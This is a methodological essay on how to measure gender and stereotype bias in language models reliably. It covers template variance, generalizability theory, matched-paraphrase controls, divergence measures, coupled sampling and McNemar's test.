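Researchers can estimate all of these parts together using generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972 for psychological measurement. They first run a generalizability study, varying several conditions at once and estimating how much variance each condition and combination contributes. In a decision study, they then use these estimates to predict how precise other designs would be.

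In *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, Kishore (2026) illustrates the method with simulated ratings of 120 requests written by learners of English. Three models rate each request five times under each of four wordings of the same scoring guide. Repeated runs of a single model and wording agree at about 0.93, where 1 is perfect agreement, but that figure doesn't show whether another wording or model would rank the requests the same way. When differences between wordings and between models also count as error, the reliability of a single rating falls to 0.74.

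Running one model five times with the same wording raises this only to 0.78. Four calls raise it to 0.84 with four wordings on one model, and to 0.88 with two wordings on each of two models. The data are simulated, so these figures illustrate the arithmetic and don't measure how unstable real models are.

Four wordings are too few to estimate the template part of the variance precisely. With that many, Kishore estimated the variance between wordings at 0.053, with a 95% interval from 0.016 to 0.996. Kishore recommends using six to ten wordings and having two experts confirm beforehand that they are equivalent. Wordings that change the scoring criteria would inflate the error, and near-copies would hide it.

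High reliability can also hide an error that every condition shares. Kishore built the simulated models to favour longer requests, and the reliability figures included this preference as real differences in quality. Averaging a bias test over many templates has the same limitation if the templates all share a feature that shifts the score, such as the informal style in Zhao and colleagues' tests.

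### Total evaluation error

Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, applies generalizability theory to language-model evaluations under the name "total evaluation error". The model splits a score into effects of the item, the prompt wording, the temperature and the language model, plus their two-way combinations and a residual for run-to-run variation. For one language model at a fixed temperature, the predicted variance of an average score is

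$$\text{Var}(\hat\theta) = \frac{\sigma_{I}^2 + \sigma_{IT}^2}{N} + \frac{\sigma_{W}^2 + \sigma_{WT}^2}{V} + \frac{\sigma_{IW}^2}{NV} + \frac{\sigma_{E}^2}{NVR}$$

where *N* is the number of items, *V* the number of wordings and *R* the number of runs of each prompt. The subscript *I* stands for items, *W* for wordings, *T* for temperature and *E* for the residual. A pair of letters marks a combination, so *σ<sub>IW</sub>* measures wording effects particular to an item, while *σ<sub>IT</sub>* and *σ<sub>WT</sub>* cover items and wordings that respond differently to temperature. The term divided by *V* alone does not shrink as the number of items grows. In Messing's simulations, naive 95% intervals therefore contained the true value less and less often as the test got larger.

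In the safety application, three language-model judges classified 141 responses as safe or unsafe. Messing used five wordings of the judges' instructions, three temperatures and eight runs, for a total of 50,760 calls. The naive standard error was 43% too small, and the naive intervals contained the true value 80% of the time, compared with 93% for the corrected intervals. In a second application, judges rated ideology on a five-point scale, and the naive intervals contained the true value 49% of the time.

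In the safety case, disagreement between judges about which particular responses were safe accounted for 44% of the variance, and prompt wording for about 4%. Using one judge instead of three would have raised the variance of the result by 106%. But a language model wrote the alternative wordings, which may resemble each other more than wordings from different research teams would, so Messing treats the estimates for wording as lower bounds.

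Prompt wording had even less effect on average scores on MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions. Differences between items within a subject accounted for 43% of the variance, and the general effect of wording accounted for about 0.5%. The naive standard error was still 57% too small, but the corrected standard error also accounted for the choice of tested model. When each model was considered separately, the naive intervals contained the true average 93% of the time.

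The 0.5% describes the general effect *g<sub>t</sub>*, which cancels in a paired test, so it doesn't justify using only one template in a bias test. None of these three applications estimates how much the wording changes the difference between two groups. That change can be large, as when a passive-voice rewording reversed the gap in Seshadri and colleagues' logical-inference test. Researchers can measure it with Messing's formula by entering each item's paired difference instead of its score, so that *σ<sub>W</sub>* measures the spread of the bias shifts. Judges need the same check, because extra strictness towards one group doesn't cancel in a paired test the way overall strictness does.

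Variation between templates also lets a developer choose a flattering result. In Messing's model, the expected gain from reporting the best of several configurations is proportional to the spread between them. The best of ten random draws is on average 1.54 standard deviations from the mean. With the illustrative template spread of 3 points, a developer who tried ten templates and published the one most favourable to women could make a true gap of 5 points in favour of men look like about 0.4 points.

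### Wordings and repeats in BiAxisBias

*BiAxisBias* measured variation from wording and from repeat runs on the same items. The researchers asked eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, whether they agreed with each of 200 stereotyped statements. They used five equivalent questions, such as "Do you agree with this statement?" and "Is this a statement you agree with?", and set the temperature to zero.

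The answer changed at least once across the five questions for 274 of the 1,600 combinations of model and statement (17.1%). Five attempts give an answer more chances to change than three, so different wordings and identical calls were compared using three attempts each on a subset of 320 combinations. The rates were 10.5% for three wordings and 6.3% for three identical calls. Because more than half as much instability appeared with no change in wording, the 10.5% can't be attributed to wording alone.

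The excess is 4.25 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 0.97 to 7.47 if the 320 combinations are treated as independent, but they come from only eight models. When the researchers resampled whole models, the interval widened to -0.53 to 8.97. When they resampled both models and statements, it widened to -2.38 to 11.06. For individual models, the difference ranged from -8.25 to +15 points. Rewording clearly added instability in some of these models, but the data do not show that it would in a typical new one.

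Each model's score, the percentage of stereotyped statements it agreed with, varied by 5 to 14 points across the five questions. The ranking of the models changed less. It was close to the ranking from all five questions combined under four of them (Kendall's τ between 0.93 and 0.98). Under the fifth, "Taking the statement as written, do you agree with it?", τ fell to 0.71, mostly because models in the middle changed places.

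Changing the task had larger effects. The researchers rewrote the statements in the style of four existing bias benchmarks, and 9 of the 28 pairs of models swapped order at least once. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the stereotyped answer 15 points less often than LLaMA-3 70B in the BBQ style and 14 points more often in the CrowS-Pairs style. Five of the nine swaps were too large to be explained by the choice of statements.

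The score also depended on which part of the response the researchers counted. They required a choice and a short explanation, and the two conflicted in 34.2% of responses. In nearly all of those, the choice matched the stereotype but the explanation did not endorse it. Given the options "man" and "woman" to complete a sentence about who is better suited to careers in science and technology, one model chose "man", but its explanation described the claim as an inaccurate bias. Forcing a choice can produce a stereotyped answer even when the model's explanation rejects the stereotype.

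### One template or many on the same budget

The same researchers also tested whether spreading a fixed number of calls over more templates gives a better estimate. They had already collected answers to all 200 statements under 360 templates, in 18 groups of 20. The groups differed in the task, the assigned role, the person said to hold the belief, or the tone. Each model's reference score was its average over all 360 templates. They then drew 200 answers per model in three ways, 10,000 times each, and compared the results with the reference scores.

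| How the 200 answers were drawn | Average error | Model pairs in the wrong order |
|---|---|---|
| One template, all 200 statements | 10.63 points | 20.6% |
| Random combinations of template and statement | 1.86 points | 4.8% |
| Stratified, covering all 18 groups | 1.75 points | 5.5% |

Because the one-template design used every statement in the reference, its error came almost entirely from the choice of template. In one draw out of 40, the error averaged over the eight models exceeded 51 points. Random sampling did about as well as 200 answers can. Given how often these models endorsed stereotypes, 200 independent yes-or-no answers would miss the reference by about 1.9 points through chance alone. Deliberately covering every group improved the score slightly but did not improve the ranking, so a simple random draw is enough.

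In the intermediate designs, the average error was 6.28 points with the 200 answers spread over four groups of templates and 3.80 points with nine groups.

The gain in this experiment is larger than one should expect in a paired bias test, partly because the 360 templates differed in more than wording. Some asked for a rating and others for a completed sentence, and some told the model to answer as a military officer or in an indignant tone. In a separate analysis of seven models, the type of task accounted for 8.7% of the variance in answers, compared with 1.4% for the assigned role and 1.0% for the tone. Averaging over different tasks may also combine answers to different questions.

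Second, *BiAxisBias* scores endorsement of stereotypes and does not compare two prompts that differ only in a person's group. If a template makes a model say "yes" more often to everything, the endorsement score rises by the full amount, but most of that rise would cancel in a paired test. The results support using many templates, but the fall from 10.63 to 1.86 does not estimate how much a paired test would gain from them.

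### Resampling templates in a paired test

Researchers can check how much a paired test depends on its templates by resampling them. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) did this for models that take images as well as text in *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos*. They edited only the face in 48 photographs of people at work, making ten versions of each with different combinations of race and gender. The source photographs serve as the templates, fixing the clothing, pose and background.

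They first removed one photograph at a time and checked whether each group difference kept its sign. They then bootstrapped by resampling whole photographs, each with all its versions. When models estimated a salary or education level from one image, the gender difference kept its sign in all eight combinations of model and question, but the bootstrap interval excluded zero in only one. The race difference kept its sign in seven combinations, and the interval excluded zero in four.

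Leaving out one of 48 photographs can barely change an average, so an unchanged sign is weak evidence that the difference would reappear with new photographs. The bootstrap is the stricter test, and for most of the gender differences in this task, the bootstrap interval included zero. The differences were much more robust when the models had to choose between two versions of the same photograph. In that task, the gender difference kept its sign in 11 of 12 combinations, and 11 intervals excluded zero.

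Chen and colleagues also changed how the prompt described the two photographs, for example as "two different people" instead of two versions of the same person. Only 0.7% to 2.7% of the choices changed. This small check used four photographs and counted only pairs on which the model made the same choice whichever image came first. This excludes many of the least stable answers, so the true sensitivity to wording is probably higher.

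### Dividing a budget

The best way to divide a budget depends on the size of each part of the variation. Suppose the 40-point spread in the illustrative test consists of 20 points between items, 20 points of item-specific wording noise and about 28 points of sampling noise. (Their squares add up to 1,600, or 40 squared.) The template spread is still 3 points, and each design runs 1,000 pairs of prompts.

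| Items | Templates | Runs of each prompt | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 1 | 3.26 points |
| 1,000 | 10, with 100 items each | 1 | 1.58 points |
| 200 | 1 | 5 | 3.71 points |
| 200 | 5, each with all 200 items | 1 | 2.24 points |

As long as new items are available, each pair should use a new one, and the items should be spread across many templates. If the items run out, it is better to reuse each one in a different template than to repeat the identical prompt. Both options take the same number of runs, and because the model draws a new answer each time, averaging across templates reduces sampling noise as well as wording noise.

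Messing's MMLU experiment followed this pattern with a pool of 200 questions. A plan that ran every prompt three times used two-thirds of its calls on repeats that added almost nothing. A plan with one wording and one run stopped improving once it had used all the questions. A plan that added more wordings at that point kept improving, and its error was half that of standard single-prompt evaluation at the same cost.

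Researchers still need some identical repeats, because otherwise they can't tell sampling noise from wording noise. Messing suggests a pilot with at least 30 items, three wordings and five runs of each prompt, which comes to at least 450 calls. A paired test runs both versions of every prompt, so it needs at least 900. Three wordings are enough to show whether wording is a major source of variation, but Kishore's wide interval suggests they are too few to measure the template spread well, so the main test should use more.

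Setting the temperature to zero doesn't replace any of this. It doesn't always remove sampling noise. In *BiAxisBias*, 6.3% of answers changed across identical calls at temperature zero. When it does make the output repeatable, it can make wording noise worse. Suppose a model answers "yes" with probability 0.52 under one wording and 0.48 under another. At a temperature of 1, switching from the first wording to the second lowers the share of "yes" answers over many runs by four percentage points, but at zero it changes the answer from always "yes" to always "no".

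As Wang points out, lowering the temperature also changes the average score, while averaging over runs does not. A test at temperature zero may therefore measure a different bias from the one users encounter at a higher setting. Setting the temperature to zero doesn't remove the template-specific bias shift either. If the template spread is 3 points, a model could return the same 5-point gap on every run, and another reasonable template could still give a gap of 2 or 8.

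## Comparing a targeted edit with a matched paraphrase

Running a bias test with many templates varies the text around the patient's gender, but not necessarily the words that express it. A prompt can indicate that a patient is female with "she", the line "Sex: female" or a woman's name, and a model may respond differently to each. Yang and colleagues therefore want researchers to compare every targeted edit with a matched paraphrase, a harmless rewording that changes about as many tokens.

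### The attribution argument

They argue that every targeted edit also changes features of the text that have nothing to do with gender, such as how common the words are and how they fit the sentence. The model's answer may depend on these features, in which case the difference between the male and female versions combines a response to gender with a response to the particular words. A single pair of prompts shows only the combined effect, so the experimenter can't attribute the whole change to gender.

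The premise that models are sensitive to wording is empirical and could be false for some models. If paraphrases barely changed a model's output, comparing a gender swap with them would leave the raw effect almost intact. But Seshadri and colleagues reversed a gender gap by putting two sentences in the passive, so researchers can't assume that wording has little effect on a model.

### Versions of a treatment

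Epidemiologists have a similar problem with questions such as "What does weight gain do to the heart?" In their textbook *Causal Inference* (2024), Hernán and Robins imagine a man who gains 20 kilograms between the ages of 35 and 40. He has a fatal heart attack at 49 if he gains the weight by exercising less, but not if he gains it by eating more, so "the effect of gaining 20 kilograms" has no single value for him. *Compound treatments and transportability of causal inference* (2011) calls an intervention that people can carry out in many ways a "compound treatment".

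The effect has a single value only if the different ways lead to the same outcome. VanderWeele and Hernan (2011), in *Causal inference under multiple versions of treatment*, write this assumption as

$$Y_j(a, k) = Y_j(a, k')$$

for every person *j* and any two versions *k* and *k′* of treatment *a*. Here *Y<sub>j</sub>(a, k)* is the outcome for person *j* under version *k* of the treatment. If the treatment is surgery and the versions are surgeons, the assumption holds when every patient would do equally well with any surgeon. The name for it is treatment variation irrelevance. In a prompt test, *j* is a patient description, *a* is the patient's gender and *k* is the wording that expresses it.

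Some variation is irrelevant. Hernán and Robins point out that a study of exercise need not specify whether people run clockwise or counterclockwise around the park. They leave such judgements to experts, who may turn out to be wrong. Researchers who study language models can instead rerun the same case with different wording and see whether the answer changes.

In *Does Obesity Shorten Life?*, Judea Pearl argues that a compound treatment such as obesity can have a definite effect. He says the effect does not depend on how someone brings obesity about, because it is defined by a hypothetical minimal intervention. By the same reasoning, a patient's gender could have a definite effect on a model's diagnosis even if no real edit isolates it. But an experimenter can only measure that effect with real edits, and so still needs to compare them with matched paraphrases.

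Yang and colleagues take three options from this literature. A researcher can define the treatment more narrowly, for example as "swapping the pronouns", express the attribute in several ways and check that the results agree, or estimate an average effect across versions of the treatment. Yang and colleagues describe their own method as a form of averaging, but it matches that description only loosely. Estimating the average effect of gender would require several ways of expressing gender, just as estimating the average effect of surgery requires several surgeons. Paraphrasing some other phrase in the description instead shows how much an edit of that size usually changes the answer. Yang and colleagues accept that their tests measure the effects of the particular edits they used, rather than the effect of gender itself.

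There is also a practical objection to separating gender from its wording. If a chatbot consistently suggested weaker painkillers for patients described as "she", women would be worse off whether the model was responding to gender or to the token. VanderWeele and Hernan make the related point that a patient who can't choose the surgeon needs to know the average result across surgeons. The attribution argument is strongest when the changes in the model's answers have no consistent direction, because a high flip rate may then reflect instability that affects men and women equally.

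### Building the paraphrase

Yang and colleagues measure the size of the targeted edit as the smallest number of token insertions, deletions and replacements that turn the original prompt into the edited one, divided by the number of tokens in the original. They then ask GPT-5.2 to paraphrase the original while changing the same share of tokens. After each attempt, they tell it what share it changed, and it tries again until that share is within 0.5 percentage points of the target. If 50 attempts fail, they keep the closest one that doesn't exceed the target.

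One of their examples is a 58-token post by a woman whose arms sometimes ache when she sneezes. Swapping her gender changes one token, or 1.7% of the text. The matched paraphrase also changes one token, turning a "somewhat intense ache" into a "fairly intense ache".

The model then answers all three prompts. If *p<sub>i</sub>* is the original prompt, *p<sub>i</sub>′* the targeted edit, *p<sub>i</sub>″* the paraphrase and *d* a measure of how far two sets of answer probabilities differ, each item gives the difference

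$$\Delta_i = d(p_i, p_i') - d(p_i, p_i'')$$

A one-sided paired t-test checks whether the average of these differences is above zero. Pairing helps because both distances are larger on close calls, where almost any edit moves the answer.

Yang and colleagues tested whether the size of a paraphrase matters by giving Llama 3.1 8B harmless paraphrases of 100 patient descriptions from MedPerturb, a benchmark of edited medical cases. The paraphrases changed 5%, 10%, 20%, 40% or 60% of the tokens. When the question was whether the patient could manage at home, the flip rate rose from 6% with the smallest paraphrases to 14% with the largest. It rose from 5% to 13% when the question was whether the patient should go to a clinic or emergency department. The rate stayed flat on a third question, about tests and referrals, but the model answered "yes" to 99% of the original prompts for that question,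 so it had little room to change.

The rise is only eight more flips on each of two questions, so its exact size is uncertain, but it is still large enough to mislead. A gender swap that changes 3% of the tokens would look harmless next to a paraphrase that changes 20%, and a complete rewrite would look harmful next to a paraphrase that changes one word.

Matching works well for small edits and poorly for large ones. Yang and colleagues made 400 paraphrases to match the four kinds of edit in MedPerturb. One kind swaps the patient's gender and another removes it. The other two change the style, one by adding uncertainty ("maybe", "I think") and the other by adding exclamations and emphatic words.

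| Share of tokens changed by the targeted edit | Number of paraphrases | Within 0.5 points of the target |
|---|---|---|
| 5% or less | 157 | 97.5% |
| 5% to 20% | 47 | 100% |
| More than 20% | 196 | 21.9% |

The style edits often rewrite the whole description. Half change more than about 55% of the tokens, and one inserts so much text that the change equals 571% of the original length. Every paraphrase that missed its target changed too few tokens. For the large edits, they fell short by an average of 27 percentage points, although a few extreme cases account for much of that.

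A paraphrase that is too small makes the targeted edit's effect look larger. This makes a null result more convincing, but if the edit does show a larger effect, some of the difference may come from its greater length. The gender edits are hardly affected, since 98% of their paraphrases were within the tolerance.

The number of tokens changed is only a rough measure of an edit's size. Removing "not" changes one token and can reverse a diagnosis. A gender swap may change a pronoun in every sentence, while the matched paraphrase changes the same number of tokens in one place. A stricter match would also account for where the changes fall and what kinds of words they affect.

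### Measuring the divergence

The Jensen–Shannon divergence measures how far apart two probability distributions are. Suppose *P* gives a model's answer probabilities for the original prompt, *Q* gives them for the edited prompt, and *M* is the average of the two. The definition builds on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares two distributions option by option:

$$KL(P\|M) = \sum_k P(k)\log_2\frac{P(k)}{M(k)}, \qquad JSD(P\|Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}KL(P\|M) + \tfrac{1}{2}KL(Q\|M)$$

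Suppose an edit lowers the probability of "yes" from 0.95 to 0.85. The average is 0.90 for "yes" and 0.10 for "no", so

$$KL(P\|M) = 0.95\log_2\frac{0.95}{0.90} + 0.05\log_2\frac{0.05}{0.10} = 0.024$$

The same calculation for *Q* gives 0.018, and the Jensen–Shannon divergence is the mean of the two, 0.021. With base-2 logarithms, the divergence ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no answers in common.

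The flip rate can rank the same changes quite differently:

| Probability of "yes" before and after the edit | Does the greedy answer flip? | Jensen–Shannon divergence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 to 0.85 | No | 0.021 |
| 0.52 to 0.48 | Yes | 0.001 |
| 0.95 to 0.05 | Yes | 0.714 |

The flip rate counts the smallest shift in the table as a full flip but does not count one that triples the chance of a "no". Like the flip rate, the divergence does not depend on the direction of the shift, so a fall from 0.95 to 0.85 gives the same value as a rise from 0.85 to 0.95.

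Yang and colleagues also report the KL divergence between *P* and *Q* directly. It has no upper limit, so a few cases where the edit makes a previously likely answer almost impossible can dominate the average.

MedPerturb's creators used a third kind of measure, mutual information. It describes how well the answer to one version of a prompt predicts the answer to the other, across the whole set of cases. If *p<sub>ab</sub>* is the share of cases in which the model answers *a* to the original and *b* to the edited prompt, and *p<sub>a·</sub>* and *p<sub>·b</sub>* are the overall shares of each answer, then

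$$MI = \sum_{a,b} p_{ab}\log_2\frac{p_{ab}}{p_{a\cdot}\,p_{\cdot b}}$$

Mutual information between the answers before and after an edit can be high even when the edit changes every answer, so a high value doesn't reliably show that the edit had little effect. Suppose a model says "yes" to 50 of 100 cases. If an edit changes no answers, the mutual information is 1 bit, the highest possible value. If the edit reverses every answer, it is also 1 bit, because each original answer still perfectly predicts the edited one. The phi coefficient, a correlation between the two sets of answers, distinguishes these cases, with a value of +1 for the first and -1 for the second.

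Mutual information also depends on how often the model says "yes". If it says "yes" to 99 of 100 cases and an edit changes nothing, the mutual information is only 0.08 bits. If the edit changes the single "no" to a "yes", the mutual information is zero.

### Repeated runs, a fixed sentence and a paraphrase

A matched paraphrase is one of three reference conditions that Yang and colleagues tried. Repeating the original prompt is the simplest, because it needs no new text or judgement about what counts as harmless, but it controls only for sampling noise.

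Another option is to put the same irrelevant sentence before every prompt. The sentence used for the medical cases was "A family member came with me to the appointment." This also changes the text, and every research team can reproduce it exactly. But its length doesn't vary with the length of the targeted edit, and any effect specific to that sentence carries over to every case, as a template-specific bias shift does. The sentence may also be relevant, since a patient with a relative to help may find it easier to manage at home.

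The result can depend on whether the edit is compared with the fixed sentence or the paraphrase. For Llama 3.1 8B and the question about managing at home, adding words such as "maybe" flipped answers 12 percentage points more often than adding the fixed sentence, but exactly as often as the matched paraphrase. Adding uncertainty changed far more text than adding the fixed sentence, which probably explains much of the 12-point difference.

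For the comparison with repeated runs, Yang and colleagues sampled ten answers to each version of a prompt at a temperature of 0.7. Two sets of ten answers will often differ a little even if the prompts are identical, so the measured divergence is usually above zero. To estimate how much divergence sampling alone produces, they pooled the 20 answers for each case, split them at random into two new sets of ten, and recalculated the average divergence, repeating this 10,000 times. An edit exceeded sampling noise if its real divergence was larger than nearly all of the shuffled values.

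The edit's effect exceeded sampling noise in 14 of the 24 combinations of edit, question and model tested. It also exceeded the effect of the matched paraphrase, on at least one of five measures, in only 2 of those 14. A researcher who relied on repeated runs would therefore have reported many effects that did not exceed those of ordinary rewording.

The drop from 14 to 2 reflects differences in how the two tests work as well as the change of reference. The repeated-run test used sampled answers, while the paraphrase test relied mainly on token probabilities. The paraphrase test is also harder to pass, because an edit must produce a bigger difference than the paraphrase does, whereas the repeated-run test can detect any difference between an edited prompt and the original.

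When a bias test uses repeated runs to measure noise, models with steadier outputs are also more likely to fail it. On the question about managing at home, swapping the patient's gender produced a divergence of about 0.02 in both the 8B and 70B versions of Llama 3.1. The divergence was significant only for the 70B model, because its sampling noise was less than half that of the 8B model, which made an effect of the same size easier to detect.

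### Simulations and control questions

Nobody knows how sensitive these models are to gender, so Yang and colleagues tested their method on simulated data in which they set the size of the effect. They started with the real log-odds of "yes" from the original medical prompts. They added random noise to each value to simulate a paraphrase. For a targeted edit, they added the same amount of noise plus a second random shift representing the attribute's effect. They ran 1,000 simulations for each combination of settings.

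With the attribute effect set to zero, the tests gave a significant result 4.3% of the time on average, close to the intended 5%, and no individual test exceeded 7.5%. With a moderate effect, tests that used the Jensen–Shannon or KL divergence often detected it, while tests that used flip rates, mutual information or the phi coefficient mostly did little better than chance. In the simulations based on the question that the 8B model nearly always answered "yes", mutual information and the phi coefficient never detected an effect of any size.

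Part of that gap arises because the simulation calculated the divergences from exact probabilities but the other measures from a single answer drawn at random from those probabilities, which added sampling noise. Researchers usually collect flip rates this way, but averaging over many runs would narrow the gap.

The simulation also shows why effects smaller than the noise are hard to find. Independent random shifts combine through their squares. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5 and the attribute effect one of 0.25, the total is

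$$\sqrt{0.5^2 + 0.25^2} = 0.56$$

A shift that varies at random around zero and is half as large as the noise therefore increases the total spread by only 12%. A shift that is always in the same direction is much easier to detect with a measure that records direction.

The simulation assumes that a paraphrase and a targeted edit contain equal amounts of noise, so its 4.3% false-positive rate shows only that the statistics work under that assumption. Real paraphrases may not meet it. If gender words are unusually influential tokens for reasons unrelated to gender, the real false-positive rate would be higher.

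Yang and colleagues also ran two checks on real models. In one, a positive control, they swapped the patient's gender and asked, "Is this patient male?" The swap flipped 87% of the 8B model's answers and 96% of the 70B model's, which was 84 and 96 percentage points more than the paraphrase flipped. All five measures detected the effect. But mutual information fell less for the 70B model, even though that model changed more of its answers. Nearly all of its answers reversed, and mutual information stays high when answers reverse consistently.

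As a negative control, they made the patient one year older and asked the same question about gender. For the 8B model, four of the five measures showed no excess over the paraphrase, and the fifth, KL divergence, was just past the significance threshold (p = 0.046). With five measures, one borderline result is not surprising. For the 70B model, none was significant.

Both controls are easy to pass. The positive control shows that the method detects a very large effect, but published gender effects on medical decisions are usually a few percentage points. The negative control uses a question with an obvious answer, so the model's answer is unlikely to change. A harder check would use a known effect of two or three points on a difficult medical question.

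### When a paraphrase changes the meaning

In one of Yang and colleagues' examples, the targeted edit added so much colourful language to the post about sneezing that the paraphrase had to be more than twice as long as the original. The paraphrasing model filled part of the extra length by adding that the pain was more of an ache than a sharp stab, and that the patient wondered whether to consider it urgent. Neither statement is in the original post, and both could reasonably affect advice about seeing a doctor.

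Yang and colleagues reply that such errors make their test conservative, because they raise the threshold that the targeted edit's effect has to exceed. If the effect still exceeds it, the finding is more secure.

Paraphrases that change the meaning can raise the measured noise floor, which makes positive results more credible but null results less so. Suppose true paraphrases flip 10% of answers and a gender swap flips 13%. If one paraphrase in ten changes the meaning, and those flip half the answers, the paraphrase flip rate rises to 14% (0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 50%). The gender swap then appears to have less effect than a harmless rewording, when it actually has more. For an auditor looking for discrimination, missing a real effect may be worse than a false alarm, so a conservative test is not always the safer choice.

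The reply also holds only if the paraphrase is large enough. With heavy rewrites, a paraphrase can fall short of its target length, which lowers the baseline the targeted edit must exceed, and also add new content, which raises that baseline. The token count doesn't show which error is larger.

Human review would catch some of the faulty paraphrases. Reviewers rejected more than a tenth of Chataigner and colleagues' preposition swaps, so the example's rate of one in ten is plausible even for small edits. Using several paraphrases of each case would also help, because a single odd rewording would have less influence. But it would not correct for a change common to all of a model's paraphrases, such as making patients sound more formal.

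### Closed models and open-ended answers

Like log-odds, both divergences require token probabilities, which some closed models do not supply. A researcher can estimate the answer probabilities by running each prompt many times, but small shifts are hard to detect this way. If the true probability of "yes" falls from 0.95 to 0.85, ten runs of each prompt will show only one fewer "yes" on average, a difference that chance could easily produce.

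The researcher also needs repeated runs for models that reason before they answer, because another run might produce different reasoning and so different probabilities for the final answer.

Open-ended text has no fixed list of answers to compare, and the probabilities of the first word are little help in determining whether a page of medical advice treats men and women differently. A researcher could have a judge sort the responses into categories and then compare how often each occurs, but the judge would introduce errors. Forcing the model to choose from a list avoids those errors, but in *BiAxisBias* the forced choice often conflicted with the model's explanation.

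### Coupling the random draws

When a test has to rely on sampled text, researchers can reduce sampling noise by giving two runs the same luck. Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, use a standard method of sampling that separates the model's probabilities from the randomness. The software draws a random number *u<sub>t</sub>* for each possible token *t* from a bell-like curve called the Gumbel distribution. It adds this number to the logarithm of the token's probability and picks the token with the highest total:

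$$\text{next token} = \arg\max_t\,(\log p_t + u_t)$$

This picks each token exactly as often as ordinary sampling would. But once the random numbers are fixed, the output depends only on the model and the prompt. Two runs are coupled if they share the same random numbers.

Suppose an edit raises the probability of answer A from 0.6 to 0.7, with B as the only alternative. If the model answers the two prompts independently, the answers differ 46% of the time (0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.7), mostly by chance. With coupled runs, they differ only 10% of the time, which equals the change in probability. If the edit has no effect and the probability stays at 0.6, independent answers still differ 48% of the time, while coupled answers never differ.

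Coupling leaves the average difference the same but makes it easier to measure. In the example, A becomes 10 percentage points more common with or without coupling, but coupling cuts the variance of the difference between two runs from 0.45 to 0.09. A researcher would therefore need only a fifth as many pairs for the same precision. In *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation*, Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) found that coupling reduced the number of samples needed on real benchmarks by up to 75%. They compared different models on the same prompt rather than different prompts on the same model, but the variance falls in both cases because the two scores tend to rise and fall together.

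Wording noise remains even with the same random numbers, because the edited prompt still changes the probabilities. Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, had Llama 3 8B write a story about a sea captain named Lyra, who finds treasure but loses everyone she loves. They changed her name to Maeve in the first sentence and regenerated the rest with the same random numbers. The new story matched the old one at first, then diverged and ended with Maeve reunited with her lost love. Removing the word "trusty" from the description of her ship also changed the story.

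The same team used coupling to look for bias. They had Llama 3 8B invent census records, then changed each person's sex and regenerated the details that followed. Most men's incomes stayed the same or fell when they were changed to women, and most women's stayed the same or rose when they were changed to men. This pattern wasn't visible in the original records, where the median income was the same for both sexes. Random variation between runs can't explain the pattern, and its consistent direction makes ordinary wording noise a less likely explanation. A harmless edit to the same records would show how much incomes move when nothing relevant changes.

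Coupling requires control over how the software samples, which usually means using an open model. It works less well on long answers because once one response contains an extra word, the same random numbers apply to different points in the two texts, and the coupling gradually weakens. For a one-word answer with known probabilities, coupling is unnecessary because the researcher can compare the probabilities directly. It is most useful for answers of moderate length, where running the original, the targeted edit and the paraphrase with the same random numbers reduces the effect of chance when comparing the two edits.

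## Amount of change and direction of change

Comparing a gender edit with a matched paraphrase shows whether the edit changes a model's answers more than ordinary rewording does, but not whether the changes favour men or women. An edit can change only a few answers, all to one group's disadvantage, or change many and still leave both groups equally well off. Flip rates and divergences measure only how much the answers change, but most claims of discrimination are about which group the changes favour.

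### Two edits with the same divergence

Suppose a model decides on loan applications from men, each with a 50% chance of approval. Changing the applicants' gender to female adds 0.5 to the log-odds of approval for every application. Paraphrasing the applications instead adds 0.5 for half of them and subtracts 0.5 for the other half.

| Edit | Chance of approval afterwards | Jensen–Shannon divergence | Average change in approval |
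|---|---|---|---|
| Gender edit | 62.2% for every application | 0.011 | +12.2 points |
| Paraphrase | 62.2% for half, 37.8% for half | 0.011 | 0 |

The main test of Yang and colleagues subtracts the paraphrase's divergence from the gender edit's divergence for each item. Here the difference is always zero, so the test would not detect any effect even with a million applications, although the model's approval rate is 12 percentage points higher for women than for men.

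The total number of flips doesn't distinguish a gender edit from a paraphrase or a rerun either, but the direction of the flips can. If the model samples its answers and each of 1,000 applications has a 50% chance of approval the first time, about 500 decisions will flip the second time, whether the prompt is identical, reworded or changed to describe a woman. After the gender edit, about 311 refusals become approvals and 189 approvals become refusals. After a paraphrase or an identical rerun, about 250 decisions flip each way.

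Real gender edits probably shift answers towards one group and also scatter them. If the scatter has a standard deviation of 0.5 log-odds, a shift of 0.25 barely increases the typical size of a change. But over 100 items the average change is 0.25 with a standard error of 0.05, so a test that keeps the sign of each change would easily detect the shift.

*When Names Change Verdicts* (2026) considers only the amount of change. For each case, it compares a targeted swap with 20 random word substitutions of the same length. The swap "wins" if it flips the verdict and at least one of the random substitutions does not. A win rate above 55% counts as evidence of systematic sensitivity. A swap can't win without flipping the verdict, so the win rate can't exceed the flip rate. A swap that flipped 40% of verdicts, all against the same group, would therefore fall short of the threshold even if the random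 substitutions never flipped any.

To measure direction, researchers need an outcome scale with one end that is better for the person than the other. Loan approval has such a scale, but the four possible diagnoses in a MedQA question do not. Log-odds are safer than percentages for measuring direction. If the chance of approval starts at 90%, the paraphrase in the example raises it to 93.7% for half of the applications and lowers it to 84.5% for the rest. The average chance of approval falls by 0.9 percentage points, although the average log-odds stay the same.

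### McNemar's test

When the only data are yes-or-no answers, the standard test of direction is McNemar's test, which dates from 1947. Let *b* be the number of pairs in which the model approves only the man and *c* the number in which it approves only the woman. If gender has no directional effect, each of these flips is equally likely to go either way, like the toss of a coin. The test statistic is

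$$z = \frac{b-c}{\sqrt{b+c}}$$

and values beyond about ±1.96 are significant at the 5% level.

If 120 of 1,000 pairs flip, the flip rate is 12% whichever direction the flips go. If 60 flips favour men and 60 favour women, *z* is zero and there is no net bias. If 80 favour men and 40 favour women, *z* is 3.65 (p ≈ 0.0003), and the model approves men 4 percentage points more often.

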